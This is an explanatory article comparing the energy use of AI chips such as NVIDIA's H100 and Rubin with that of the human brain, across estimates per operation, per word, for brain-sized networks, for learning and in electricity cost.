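# Specialised AI chips, GPUs and the energy cost of brain-like computation

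## What are GPUs, specialised chips and brain-like computation?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable chip with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but their parallel arithmetic also suits neural networks, the programs behind today's AI. GPUs are now the main chips for AI, alongside chips designed only for AI. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of both kinds, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. One such chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

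A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Researchers have asked how much energy a chip needs to do as much computing as a brain, and how much of the difference better chips could remove. The energy gap is the ratio between the energy the chip and the brain use for that computing. Published estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude, largely because researchers measure different things.

### Power, energy and arithmetic

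A watt is a rate of one joule of energy per second. Electricity is billed in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Over a day, a 20-watt brain uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours and a 1,000-watt chip uses 24, fifty times as much. This comparison ignores how much work each does. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) criticises this omission in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired engineering.

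The usual unit of work for chips is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers. A computer stores each floating-point number as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Because a watt is a joule per second, dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its watts gives its operations per joule.

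NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, can serve as the example. In a data sheet of June 2026 NVIDIA gives it a peak speed of 17.5 petaFLOP/s (17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) on 8-bit numbers, and assumes a draw of 1,800 watts per GPU when comparing it with an older chip:

17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 1,800 W ≈ 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

Each operation therefore uses about a tenth of a trillionth of a joule, at best. "8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits, and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. The same chip reaches 35 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers but only 0.13 with its ordinary 32-bit units, so at equal power its operations per joule vary about 270-fold with the number format. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4 as they learned how little precision their models need, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

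The wattage is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the final rating at 2,300 watts. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a complete 100-megawatt site, which works out at 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the site's other equipment, and about 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. Counting the whole site's power instead of the chip's alone thus lowers the efficiency figure by more than a quarter. All of these figures assume peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

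### How a neural network produces a token

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the stored numbers that it has learned, arranged in layers. A language model handles text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. To produce one token, the chip first turns the text so far into lists of numbers. Then, layer by layer, it reads the weights from memory, multiplies them by the numbers coming out of the layer before, and adds up the products. The last layer yields a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the whole process starts again for the token after that. Each weight in use therefore costs about one multiplication and one addition per token. (In "mixture-of-experts" models, a common design for large models, each token uses only some of the weights.)

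Reading the weights takes much longer than doing the arithmetic. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights fills 10 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of main memory, but Olin-Ammentorp points out that the fast shared memory beside its arithmetic units holds only 50 megabytes, so the chip must read nearly all the weights from main memory again for every token. That takes 3 milliseconds at the 3.35 terabytes per second that NVIDIA lists for this chip. The 20 billion operations for each token take 10 microseconds at the chip's peak of 2 petaFLOP/s. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Moving data also tends to use more energy than arithmetic does.

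Operators save energy by batching requests. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to many users' requests before fetching the next. If one pass through the weights uses *k* joules and each request adds *m* joules, a batch of *b* requests uses about *m* + *k*/*b* joules per token. Larger batches therefore use less energy per token, but each user waits longer.

Some of the traffic does not shrink this way. A language model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a key-value cache. Each request normally has its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. The best measure of a whole system's efficiency is therefore throughput per kilowatt, meaning tokens per second for each kilowatt drawn, at a stated response speed. Without the response speed, the figure is of little use, since an operator can raise it just by making users wait.

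All of this describes inference, which means running a finished model. The model's weights are produced earlier, during training. The chips run the network on an example, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this many times. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. If enough people use a model, inference can still use more energy over its lifetime than training did.

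Training and inference also place different demands on hardware. Training must keep many intermediate results in memory and spread the work over many chips that constantly exchange data, whereas inference has to produce answers quickly. Because the weights don't change during ordinary inference, engineers can in principle build a chip around one particular set of them.

### From general to specific chips

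Chip designers can trade flexibility for efficiency, and the chips that run AI lie along a scale between the two.

| Kind of chip | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Central processing unit (CPU) | Any program, including ones that branch unpredictably |
| GPU | Any program that repeats the same steps on many numbers at once |
| GPU with matrix units | The same, with added circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers |
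| AI-only chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium | Neural networks of many kinds |
| Chip for one kind of model, such as Groq's language processing unit | Chiefly the running of language models |
| Chip for one model | A single trained network, with its weights fixed in the circuits |

"Specialised chip" here means a chip designed only for AI, such as the TPU, or for something narrower. Engineers also call such a chip an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC).

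The matrix unit, which NVIDIA calls a tensor core, brought GPUs closest to the specialised chips. An ordinary arithmetic unit processes numbers one element at a time, while a tensor core multiplies and sums two small grids of numbers in a single instruction. Nearly all the arithmetic in neural networks is of this kind, so the gain was large, and the rest of the chip could stay programmable.

More specialised chips save more energy only while the work stays within what the designers foresaw. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), a survey of the whole range of chips, finds that TPU-style chips lose some of their energy advantage when a program departs from the expected shapes of data or must often fetch data from outside the chip. More rigid chips are less able to handle new kinds of operation. If researchers invent a new variant of a step in the model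 and the chip has no circuit for it, a general processor has to do the work, and moving the data there and back can use up the energy saved.

Present GPUs are also partly specialised, though, and become more so with each generation. In revising its Blackwell GPU as Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised the speed on 4-bit numbers, which have little use outside AI, by half. It cut the speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, from 40 trillion operations per second to 1.39 trillion, according to a table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Rubin brings this back up to 33 trillion, so the trend is not all one way. NVIDIA also doubled the speed at which Blackwell Ultra computes exponentials, in order to speed up attention, the step in which a language model weighs the earlier tokens against one another. Rubin goes further, with dedicated circuits for low-precision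 arithmetic and a separate stage that discards the less important parts of the attention calculation, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

"Specialised" is a relative term. A TPU is specialised compared with a 2016 GPU, which had no tensor cores, but much less so compared with Rubin. Any claimed saving from a specialised chip over a GPU therefore depends on which GPU was used, and older comparisons usually overstate the saving over current GPUs.

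### The brain as a computer

The brain's computing elements are neurons, cells that send brief electrical impulses to one another across junctions called synapses. The brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or some 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) also gives the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain's power use. Neurons are slow and mostly silent, and Olin-Ammentorp assumes an average of 0.7 impulses per second. The strength of a synapse determines how much an arriving impulse affects the next neuron, so a synapse acts roughly like a weight, and one impulse passing through one synapse (a synaptic operation) is often compared with one multiplication and addition. The synapse both stores its value and applies it, so memory and computing are in the same place and nothing has to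 be brought in from elsewhere. The brain is efficient without batching, and it has no separate training phase, since it learns while it works.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 count of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates that four brains are only enough to place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later count of five elderly women's brains, by Roberto Lent's group, places it between 61 and 73 billion. Lent defended the 86 billion figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly matters for energy comparisons, because the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

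The firing rate is a bigger concern. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts the average at only 0.16 impulses per second for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and describes an average much above one as unlikely. The difference between 0.16 and 0.7 is another factor of four. The estimate is based on the neocortex's energy use and the energy each impulse requires, rather than a count of impulses. The neocortex accounts for only 44 per cent of the brain's energy use, so the rest of the brain may behave differently.

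Even when memory and computing are in one place, impulses still have to travel between neurons. Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* that this takes far more energy than the computing.

### Two senses of brain-like computation

"Brain-like computation" can mean doing as much computing as a brain, by any method. It can also mean computing by the brain's methods, with impulses, units that are silent most of the time, and memory stored in synapses. The difference matters because a chip can be good at one and poor at the other.

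After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. These estimates don't assume that the brain performs anything like a FLOP, or that the machine resembles a brain. A single Rubin GPU, which works nothing like a brain, already exceeds the 10¹⁵ figure, at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

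Brains also store information, however, and Carlsmith deliberately assumes that memory is plentiful. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's long-term storage at 59 to 590 terabytes, by multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits each. Rubin has 0.288 terabytes of memory, about half a per cent of the lower figure, although the same chip appears equivalent to seventeen brains when one counts operations.

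Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain. Their circuits, like neurons, stay idle until a signal arrives, so they can use very little energy when signals are rare, as in a sensor that monitors for one sound all day. Xu and colleagues find the advantage most reliable in such tasks. It fades as signals become more frequent, because the chip spends more energy passing them around. Most current AI models are dense, meaning that nearly every unit is active at every step. Converting such a model to impulses adds work and can lose much of the inactivity that the chip's efficiency depends on.

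## How large is the energy gap between chips and the brain?

Estimates of the ratio of a chip's energy use to the brain's range from below one, where the chip uses less energy, to tens of millions, depending on the measure. Some researchers count arithmetic operations, some count words, and others estimate the energy needed to run or train a network as large as a brain. The comparisons below assume that the brain uses 20 watts unless another figure is given.

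### Energy per operation

Researchers have to estimate how many operations the brain performs per second. Carlsmith does this mainly by counting impulses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, a brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. The next step is to decide how much arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce the useful effect of one synaptic operation.

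Imitating the effect of one impulse at a synapse may take a single FLOP. An impulse either arrives or doesn't, so a computer can imitate its effect by adding one stored number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most of the studies he cites find that a synapse's strength holds about 5 bits or fewer.

In real synapses, the effect of an impulse builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which may matter when many impulses arrive close together. One researcher in Carlsmith's review, Rahul Sarpeshkar, budgets 40 FLOP per impulse for this alone. Neurons must also combine their inputs to determine whether they fire, and synapses change strength as the brain learns. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per impulse, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range plausibly covers firing decisions and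 learning as well. His central guess is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he sees less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

Older estimates by the same method were often higher because they assumed higher firing rates. In 1998 Nick Bostrom used 100 impulses per second and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations per second. The brain does not have enough energy for its neurons to fire that often on average. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 impulses per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

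Dividing the central guess by the brain's power gives its operations per joule:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives NVIDIA's H100 an efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers, counting the energy used by the whole server. By that figure, the brain is about 36 times as efficient. But at the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain performs only 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, and the H100 is nearly three times as efficient. At the high end, the brain is about 3,600 times as efficient as the H100.

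Rubin, the 2026 GPU, does 9.7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule at its peak. This cuts the gap to about 5-fold on the central estimate for the brain and about 520-fold on the high one, while on the low estimate the chip is 19 times as efficient as the brain. Some of the improvement comes from using shorter numbers. The H100 peaks at 2 petaFLOP/s for 700 watts on 8-bit numbers, so Rubin is about 3.4 times as efficient at the same precision. With 4-bit numbers, which may be enough for many synapses, Rubin's central gap would be 2.6-fold. But a program that reaches only half the peak speed doubles the gap. Four years of chip development have changed the gap by less than a factor of ten, while the uncertainty about the brain spans a factor of 10,000.

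Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's operations more narrowly, assuming 0.7 impulses per second and one operation per impulse, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey Olin-Ammentorp used fall short of the lower figure, though some that work on 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. Olin-Ammentorp expected the rest of the gap to close within about a decade. Rubin, at 9.7 trillion, is already within the brain's range. If the whole brain fired at the rate AI Impacts estimates for the neocortex, 0.16 impulses per second, the range would drop to between 0.8 and 8 trillion, below Rubin's figure. However, chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so if one synaptic operation is equivalent to the pair, the chip's figure has to be halved.

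Another way to estimate the brain's computing, without counting impulses, is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10⁹ calculations per second to do the work of the retina, and from this he got 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared the brain with several deep learning systems in 2019 and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does, but they are close to his central figure.

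### The case for a much larger number

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think these estimates are far too low and put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They start from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, then multiply by about a thousand because real neurons are more complicated than the units of an artificial network, and by about another hundred because neurons compute more often than they fire.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base the factor of a thousand on an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the signals of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the human brain. The network needed about 1,000 artificial units and hundreds of thousands of weights. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which would be unnecessary if it only stored a number. They justify the factor of a hundred by arguing that a neuron continuously computes whether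 to fire, and that it can fire about 100 times per second. They compare counting only the impulses to estimating the size of a file by counting its 1s.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate would make a 20-watt brain 3.6 million to 36 million times as efficient as an H100. They put the gap at five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, because they compare the cost of running a machine that matches the brain with a human wage.

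The factor of a hundred looks too high. Carlsmith counts firing decisions separately from synapses. If 86 billion neurons each decide 100 times per second, they make fewer than 10¹³ decisions per second, and at 100 FLOP per decision that is still below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The factor applies to the whole total only if a computer has to update every synapse at every step, including synapses where no impulse has arrived. Some brain simulations do this, and with one-millisecond steps they need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ synapse updates per second. Carlsmith regards skipping the idle synapses as an engineering problem and sees no sign that the brain's abilities depend on the extra updates.

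Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Carlsmith, raised two further objections in an exchange with the pair, one of them from physics. Erasing a bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Christiano assumes that a 16-bit operation erases at least 16 bits, so 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 5 watts even in a perfect machine, and 10²¹ would take 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. A computer may still need many FLOP to imitate a physical process that itself erases few bits, but the high FLOP figure would then reflect the computing needed for the imitation and be a poor measure of how much useful computing the brain does.

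Christiano's other objection is about driving, which draws on sight, prediction, planning and control. He guesses that driving occupies about a tenth of the brain. On the pair's lower estimate, that tenth performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, whereas he puts the computers in self-driving cars at about 10¹⁴. Even if software were a thousand times as efficient as the brain, the cars would have only a hundredth of the computing power they need, and it would be astonishing if they could drive at all. Yet when he wrote in 2023, the public could, loosely speaking, hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix. More generally, if an artificial neuron were millions of times less capable than a biological one, it is hard to see how AI could rival people at recognising images.

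Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they don't think software has to simulate neurons precisely to be as useful. They also concede in their paper that if AI does come to do human work at human cost by 2043, they are more than 99 per cent sure it will be because the software needs far less computing than they attribute to the brain. So even on their account, chips would not have to close the gap in the millions.

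### Copying the brain's method or simulating its parts

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly everything people can, and Byrnes requires it to invent new science as well as John von Neumann did. He thinks 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on what such a system needs, once engineers have had a few years to refine the software. The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022, comes close to that speed on its own.

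He lowers Carlsmith's figures. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, since the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding, and he thinks 0.1 impulses per second is a better guess than 1. He also counts only one FLOP per impulse. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then suggests dividing by a further factor of perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the size of this factor.

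Byrnes's analogy is a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. He later added the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that generally ran at 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC to run in real time, but emulators good enough to play on had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

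The analogy works well against estimates based on detailed simulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that tracks single molecules. The second figure does not imply that the brain does 10⁴³ useful operations per second. The network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained has a similar weakness, since it reproduces a neuron's behaviour whether or not all of that behaviour matters for thinking.

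The analogy less clearly justifies another division by 100. Counting one FLOP per impulse already simplifies a synapse greatly by leaving out its proteins and voltages. A lower figure requires most impulses to do less useful work than one addition, which is possible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that an H100 has about 80,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, so counting one FLOP for each transistor would be a large overestimate. Byrnes cites a model of pyramidal neurons in which synapses act roughly like the ANDs and ORs of digital logic. If that is right, an impulse is closer to the switching of a transistor than to a multiplication. But people designed the calculator and the console and understand how they work. Although biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, no one had a simulation that behaved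 like the worm across a wide range of situations in 2020, when Carlsmith wrote.

It seems reasonable to accept 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a serious possibility and leave out the extra factor until someone can support it. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the H100 would use only 3.6 times as much energy as the brain, and Rubin at peak speed would use half as much.

### Energy per word and per task

Another approach is to compare energy per word instead of per operation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 1,200 joules a minute, and people converse at about 200 words per minute, so Olin-Ammentorp estimates 6 joules per spoken word. The figure is 12 joules for a slow speaker, at 100 words per minute, and 4 for a fast one, at 300. Olin-Ammentorp took the energy per token of 12 language models from ML.Energy, a public benchmark that ran them on recent NVIDIA GPUs, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used less energy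 per word than people do, and the difference was statistically significant.

The brain also sees, hears and regulates the body while a person talks, so one could object to counting all 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp does so because a person can't switch these functions off. A more serious limitation is that the models' low energy figures depend on batching, so the comparison holds for a busy service with many users but may fail for a model that serves one person.

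Speech also takes about the least energy per word of any way a person can produce words. Someone who spends four hours on a 1,000-word article uses 288 joules of brain energy per word, 48 times the figure for conversation. The energy a language model uses per word also varies with the task. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model that writes 19 hidden tokens for each one the user sees needs about twenty times the energy per visible word. Six joules per word is therefore a fair yardstick for chat but not for difficult work.

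Total energy is a better comparison for long tasks. In an eight-hour working day, a brain uses 160 watt-hours, or 576,000 joules. A Rubin GPU at 1,800 watts uses that much in 5 minutes and 20 seconds. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, uses less energy than the brain for the same day's work only if its share of the hardware adds up to less than 5 minutes and 20 seconds of GPU time. The day's energy would cover 192,000 tokens at 3 joules each, the rate at which a model just matches human speech. An agent that repeatedly rereads a large body of code could exceed that number, although a chip can process many input tokens in parallel and so uses less energy per token than when generating output.

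The comparison also depends on how much of each system is counted. A human body uses about 100 watts, five times as much as its brain. A server with eight H100s draws up to 11.3 kilowatts, twice as much as the GPUs inside it, and cooling the server takes additional power. Comparing the whole body with the bare chip would make the chip look five times more efficient than comparing it with the brain alone. Counting only the brain but including the server and its cooling would favour the brain.

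### Running a network the size of a brain

The figures per operation leave out memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Jacob Cannell worked out the energy cost of the problem in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to the best possible computer. He imagines a GPU that runs a neural network with as many weights as the brain has synapses, about 10¹⁵ bits in all. On a large GPU of 2021, each bit travels about 3 centimetres from the memory chips to the arithmetic units, and Cannell puts the cost at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. One pass through the network then takes

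10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm × 3 × 10⁷ nm = 3,000 J

At 100 passes per second, fetching the weights would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the brain's power, not including the power used for arithmetic. The brain moves only its neurons' signals, and because it has about 10,000 times as many connections as neurons, it has about 10,000 times less to move.

A hundred full passes per second is a demanding assumption, since Cannell himself estimates that a synapse operates only about once every two seconds. If a chip could fetch only the weights whose neurons had fired, memory traffic would fall 200-fold and power would fall to 1.5 kilowatts, 75 times the brain's. Chips would do this inefficiently, because they fetch memory in blocks and the active weights would be scattered. Mixture-of-experts models skip whole groups of weights, which is a coarser version of the same idea.

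Sharing weights among many copies of a network narrows the gap more. Cannell estimates that one 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so it would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network. Together, these GPUs could run 1,000 copies as a batch, using each weight they fetch for every copy. The power per copy would then drop to about 1 kilowatt, 50 times the brain's. This works only if there is enough work for 1,000 copies at once and they all use the same weights. If each copy learned from its own experience, it would need its own weights, and most of the saving would be lost.

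For a given network and set of chips, the gap depends on how many copies the chips run, and newer chips make this effect larger. A single mind with the 59 to 590 terabytes that Olin-Ammentorp estimates for the brain would occupy 205 to 2,049 Rubin GPUs. At full power, they would draw 370 kilowatts to 3.7 megawatts, or 18,000 to 180,000 times as much as a brain. But 205 Rubins could also do enough arithmetic for about 3,600 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. If they ran that many copies, and had room for each copy's short-term memory, each copy would use about 100 watts, or 5 times as much as a brain.

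All of this assumes that an artificial mind needs one stored weight per synapse, which Byrnes doubts. He reasons that at least a tenth of the cortex must hold the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10¹⁰ bits. Scaling up gives roughly 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Either amount fits into one Rubin, so even without sharing, a single mind would need at most 1,800 watts, 90 times the brain's power.

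According to Byrnes, Cannell objected that compressing the brain's memory so far would require more arithmetic. Byrnes answered by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and learn from it. By his own estimate for the brain, a tenth of the cortex does ten times that in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, so compact storage doesn't seem to have made GPT-3 slow. The comparison is rough, because a token is not a thought and GPT-3 was far less capable than a person. Byrnes has also conceded that he confused the useful information in a brain with the room it needs for learning. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of ideas that mostly turn out wrong, so his low figure is more convincing for a mind that has finished learning than for one that is still learning.

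### Energy for learning

Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's energy use, about 100 watts, towards human learning because the body gathers the experience. Over 25 years, that adds up to 22 megawatt-hours, about the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights. Training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours. Each thousand equals the energy used over 25 years by 46 human bodies, or by 228 human brains.

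A trained model and a 25-year-old have learned different things. By Cannell's estimates, GPT-3 trained on roughly 100 billion words, while a person takes in perhaps 10 billion in a long life, along with a great deal of sight, sound and touch that GPT-3 never had. The amounts of practice are closer in Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level after about 40,000 games, which Cannell estimates is about what a professional plays in ten years. But much of its computing went into evaluating imagined positions, at least ten times as many per move as a person would evaluate.

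A newborn's brain is not a blank network, and including evolution on the human side would change the comparison enormously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders review Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing needed to train a human-level AI, which range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a single human lifetime, to about 10⁵⁰, based on every animal in evolutionary history. They argue for the lifetime estimate because the human genome holds only billions of bits, many of them repetitive, which they think is far too little to pass on the results of so much computation. This is a good argument against counting all of evolution's computation towards each brain, though a few well-chosen bits about how to build a learner could still matter a lot.

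Human and AI learning differ most in how many minds share the result. Byrnes estimates that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that this ratio is several hundred million. He has no firm explanation for the difference, but he passes on one suggestion that a network as large as a brain would ideally learn for millions of years, far longer than people live.

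That ratio matters less than it would if every copy of a model needed its own training, because a company trains a model once and copies it. A billion watt-hours of training energy divided among a million users is one kilowatt-hour each, about as much as a brain uses in two days. The brain keeps its advantage where a system has to learn continually from one person or one place, because the energy used for that learning can't be divided among many users.

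### The measures side by side

When many people use the same AI, the energy gap per operation is the most relevant figure, because the energy used for memory and training is spread across all of them. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a current chip running at peak speed uses about 5 times as much energy per operation as the brain, and perhaps 10 times as much in practice. An artificial mind with a brain's worth of memory to itself would use tens of thousands of times as much energy as the brain.

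| Measure | Energy gap | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Per operation, brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s | H100: 0.4; Rubin: 0.05 | 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 impulses per second, 1 FLOP per impulse |
| Per operation, brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | H100: 3.6; Rubin: 0.5 | Byrnes's upper bound for efficient software |
| Per operation, brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | H100: 36; Rubin: 5 | Carlsmith's central estimate |
| Per operation, brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | H100: 3,600; Rubin: 520 | 10¹⁵ synapses, 1 impulse per second, 100 FLOP per impulse |
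| Per operation, brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s | H100: 3.6 to 36 million; Rubin: 0.5 to 5 million | Every neuron is as complex as a small network and recomputes 100 times per second |
| Per spoken word | Below 1 | 6 joules per human word, two tokens per word, many users served together |
| Brain-sized network, one mind, GPUs of 2021 | 15,000 | All weights fetched 100 times per second |
| Brain-sized network, one mind, Rubin | 18,000 to 180,000 | 59 to 590 terabytes of weights, all GPUs at full power |
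| Brain-sized network, 1,000 copies, GPUs of 2021 | 50 | All copies use the same weights |
| Learning, model with 10 billion weights | 1 (whole body) or 5 (brain only) | One training run against 25 years of one person's life |
| Learning, per billion watt-hours of training | 46 (whole body) or 228 (brain only) | The same, with no sharing among users |

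## What would the electricity for brain-like computation cost?

A large energy gap need not be expensive, because electricity is cheap compared with human labour. Byrnes once wrote that a computer as capable as a brain could draw 10,000 times as much power and still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage, then $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. A reader calculated that it would cost more than that. Ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the cheapest price in the United States at the time. The reader knew of no state with a minimum wage that high.

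Byrnes had used 12 watts for the brain, so a machine drawing 10,000 times as much power would cost $12 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He traced a 12-watt figure to an article that assigned the brain a fifth of the body's resting energy use. By that rule, an average man's brain uses 16.9 watts and an average woman's 13.1, which the article rounded down. Kety (1957), one of the older works behind the rule, gives 20 watts directly. Byrnes trusted that figure most, though smaller people probably use less. He then changed the multiple in his claim from 10,000 to 1,000. A machine drawing 1,000 times 20 watts uses 20 kilowatts and costs $2 an hour at the same price, which leaves room for cooling and more expensive electricity.

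### The cost per hour

The sum behind both versions is

cost per hour = gap × 0.02 kW × price per kWh

An hour here means the amount of computing one brain does in an hour. A machine that thinks ten times as fast draws ten times the power for a tenth of the time, so the electricity for a given piece of work costs the same. The table adds an assumed 30 per cent to the formula's result to cover cooling and other overheads.

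| Energy gap | Power with cooling | Cost per hour at 10 cents per kWh | Cost per hour at 20 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 kW | $0.03 | $0.05 |
| 100 | 2.6 kW | $0.26 | $0.52 |
| 1,000 | 26 kW | $2.60 | $5.20 |
| 10,000 | 260 kW | $26 | $52 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 MW | $260 | $520 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 MW | $2,600 | $5,200 |

Electricity costs as much as a worker paid $15 an hour when the gap reaches about 5,800 at the lower electricity price, or about 2,900 at the higher one. Most estimates for widely shared AI are far below either figure. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain gives Rubin a gap of 5, which costs about a cent an hour, and the gap of 50 that Cannell found for 1,000 copies sharing their weights costs 13 cents an hour. But a single mind with a brain's worth of memory to itself has a gap of 18,000 to 180,000 on Rubin, which would cost $47 to $470 an hour at the lower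 price, so even the corrected form of Byrnes's argument fails in that case.

Renting space in someone else's data centre costs even more. The reader had recently received a quote of about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 200 kilowatts would cost $80 an hour. The reader doubted that a machine this expensive would change much unless it did highly skilled work, but expected people to build a demonstration even if the gap were a factor of a million.

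### Electricity's share of the total cost

The formula leaves out the cost of the chips and buildings. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* says power can make up 40 per cent of an AI data centre's operating expenses. But operating expenses don't include buying the equipment, and NVIDIA has a reason to stress power because it is selling efficiency.

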